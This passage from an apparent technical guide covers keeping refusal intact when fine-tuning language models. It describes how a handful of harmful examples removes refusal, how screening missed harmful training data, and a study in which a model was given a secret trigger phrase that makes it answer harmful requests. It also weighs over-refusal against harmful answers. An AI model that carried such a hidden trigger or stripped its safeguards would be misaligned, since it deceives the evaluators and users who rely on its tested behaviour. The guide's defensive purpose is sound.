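Freezing layers preserved refusal when 5 in 100 training examples were harmful but failed at 15, and someone who wants to remove refusal can use as many harmful examples as they like. Lee and colleagues also found that training designed around a protection can defeat it, even if the protection worked well in ordinary fine-tuning. Developers of open weights should therefore not count any of these methods as a safeguard against misuse.

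A provider that runs the training on its own machines is in a stronger position because it can screen the data, mix in refusal examples that the customer can't remove, and test the result before release. In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested making such refusal examples mandatory, but they also found limits to each step. OpenAI's screening at the time let through all 100 of their openly harmful examples. GPT-4 caught those but flagged none of the ten persona examples.

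Testing can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned one model to behave well unless a request contained a secret phrase. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase, close to the starting model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% of requests with it. An assessor who receives a model from an unknown source can't rule out such a trigger with a standard benchmark, however many prompts it contains, and needs to know who trained the model and on what.

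### A worked choice

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune an open-weight model of about 8 billion parameters on 5,000 support transcripts. The transcripts come from its own staff, so any harmful examples got in by accident. The team guesses that 25 of the transcripts, or 0.5%, may be harmful.

Screening the training data comes first because it reduces the number of harmful examples that the other protections have to withstand. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 25 harmful examples removed refusal from all six models. If a dataset contains 25, and the screening judge catches 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the team has about 120 flagged transcripts to read. On average, two or three harmful examples remain, and there is a 97% chance that no more than five do. Screening alone isn't enough, because five harmful examples removed refusal from Llama-3.1-8B in every run.

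The team then adds 500 replay examples, half of them refusals and half helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The helpful half should include requests from the team's own field, such as how to report a stolen card. At three epochs and a batch size of 16, training takes about 1,030 steps instead of 940. Distillation also needs the starting model's scores for the replay examples, which take up roughly 13 gigabytes with 100-token answers, a vocabulary of 128,000 and two bytes per score.

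Whether to use replay, distillation or both depends on what users ask. Take the assistant from the earlier example, which receives five harmful requests and 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding ones a day. Applying the Llama rates measured by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, with XSTest standing in for the harmless requests, gives these totals over 100 days:

| Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
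|---|---|---|
| Plain | 192 | 175 |
| Replay | 6 | 1,245 |
| Distillation | 25 | 225 |
| Both | 7 | 525 |

Distillation prevents most of the harmful answers but causes about 50 extra refusals. Adding replay prevents another 18 harmful answers but causes 300 more refusals. Distillation alone would probably be enough for a shop's support assistant, while a service for teenagers might well use both. These totals come from runs with harmless task data and a replay set that was 70% refusals, so they are useful for comparing the options but not for predicting the number of harmful answers or refusals.

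The same calculation for Mistral would give more than 230 harmful answers under distillation, because the starting model already gave them so often. The team would do better to choose another starting model than to train more refusals into this one.

The team tunes the learning rate for task accuracy, saves several versions of the model, and tests each one for refusal, over-refusal and accuracy. If harmful answers rise by more than the team's limit, the easiest next step is to search the transcripts again for harmful examples, since a few missed ones are a likely cause. After that, the team can try a lower learning rate or averaged weights. Freezing the lower layers is worth trying if at most a handful of harmful examples could remain in the data. SafeLoRA is worth trying if the pretrained weights are available and the team tests several thresholds on its own task.

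When the team fine-tunes on new transcripts next year, it should include the replay set again. It should still use the original model's scores as the distillation target, because the fine-tuned model's scores would carry over any loss of refusal from earlier fine-tuning.
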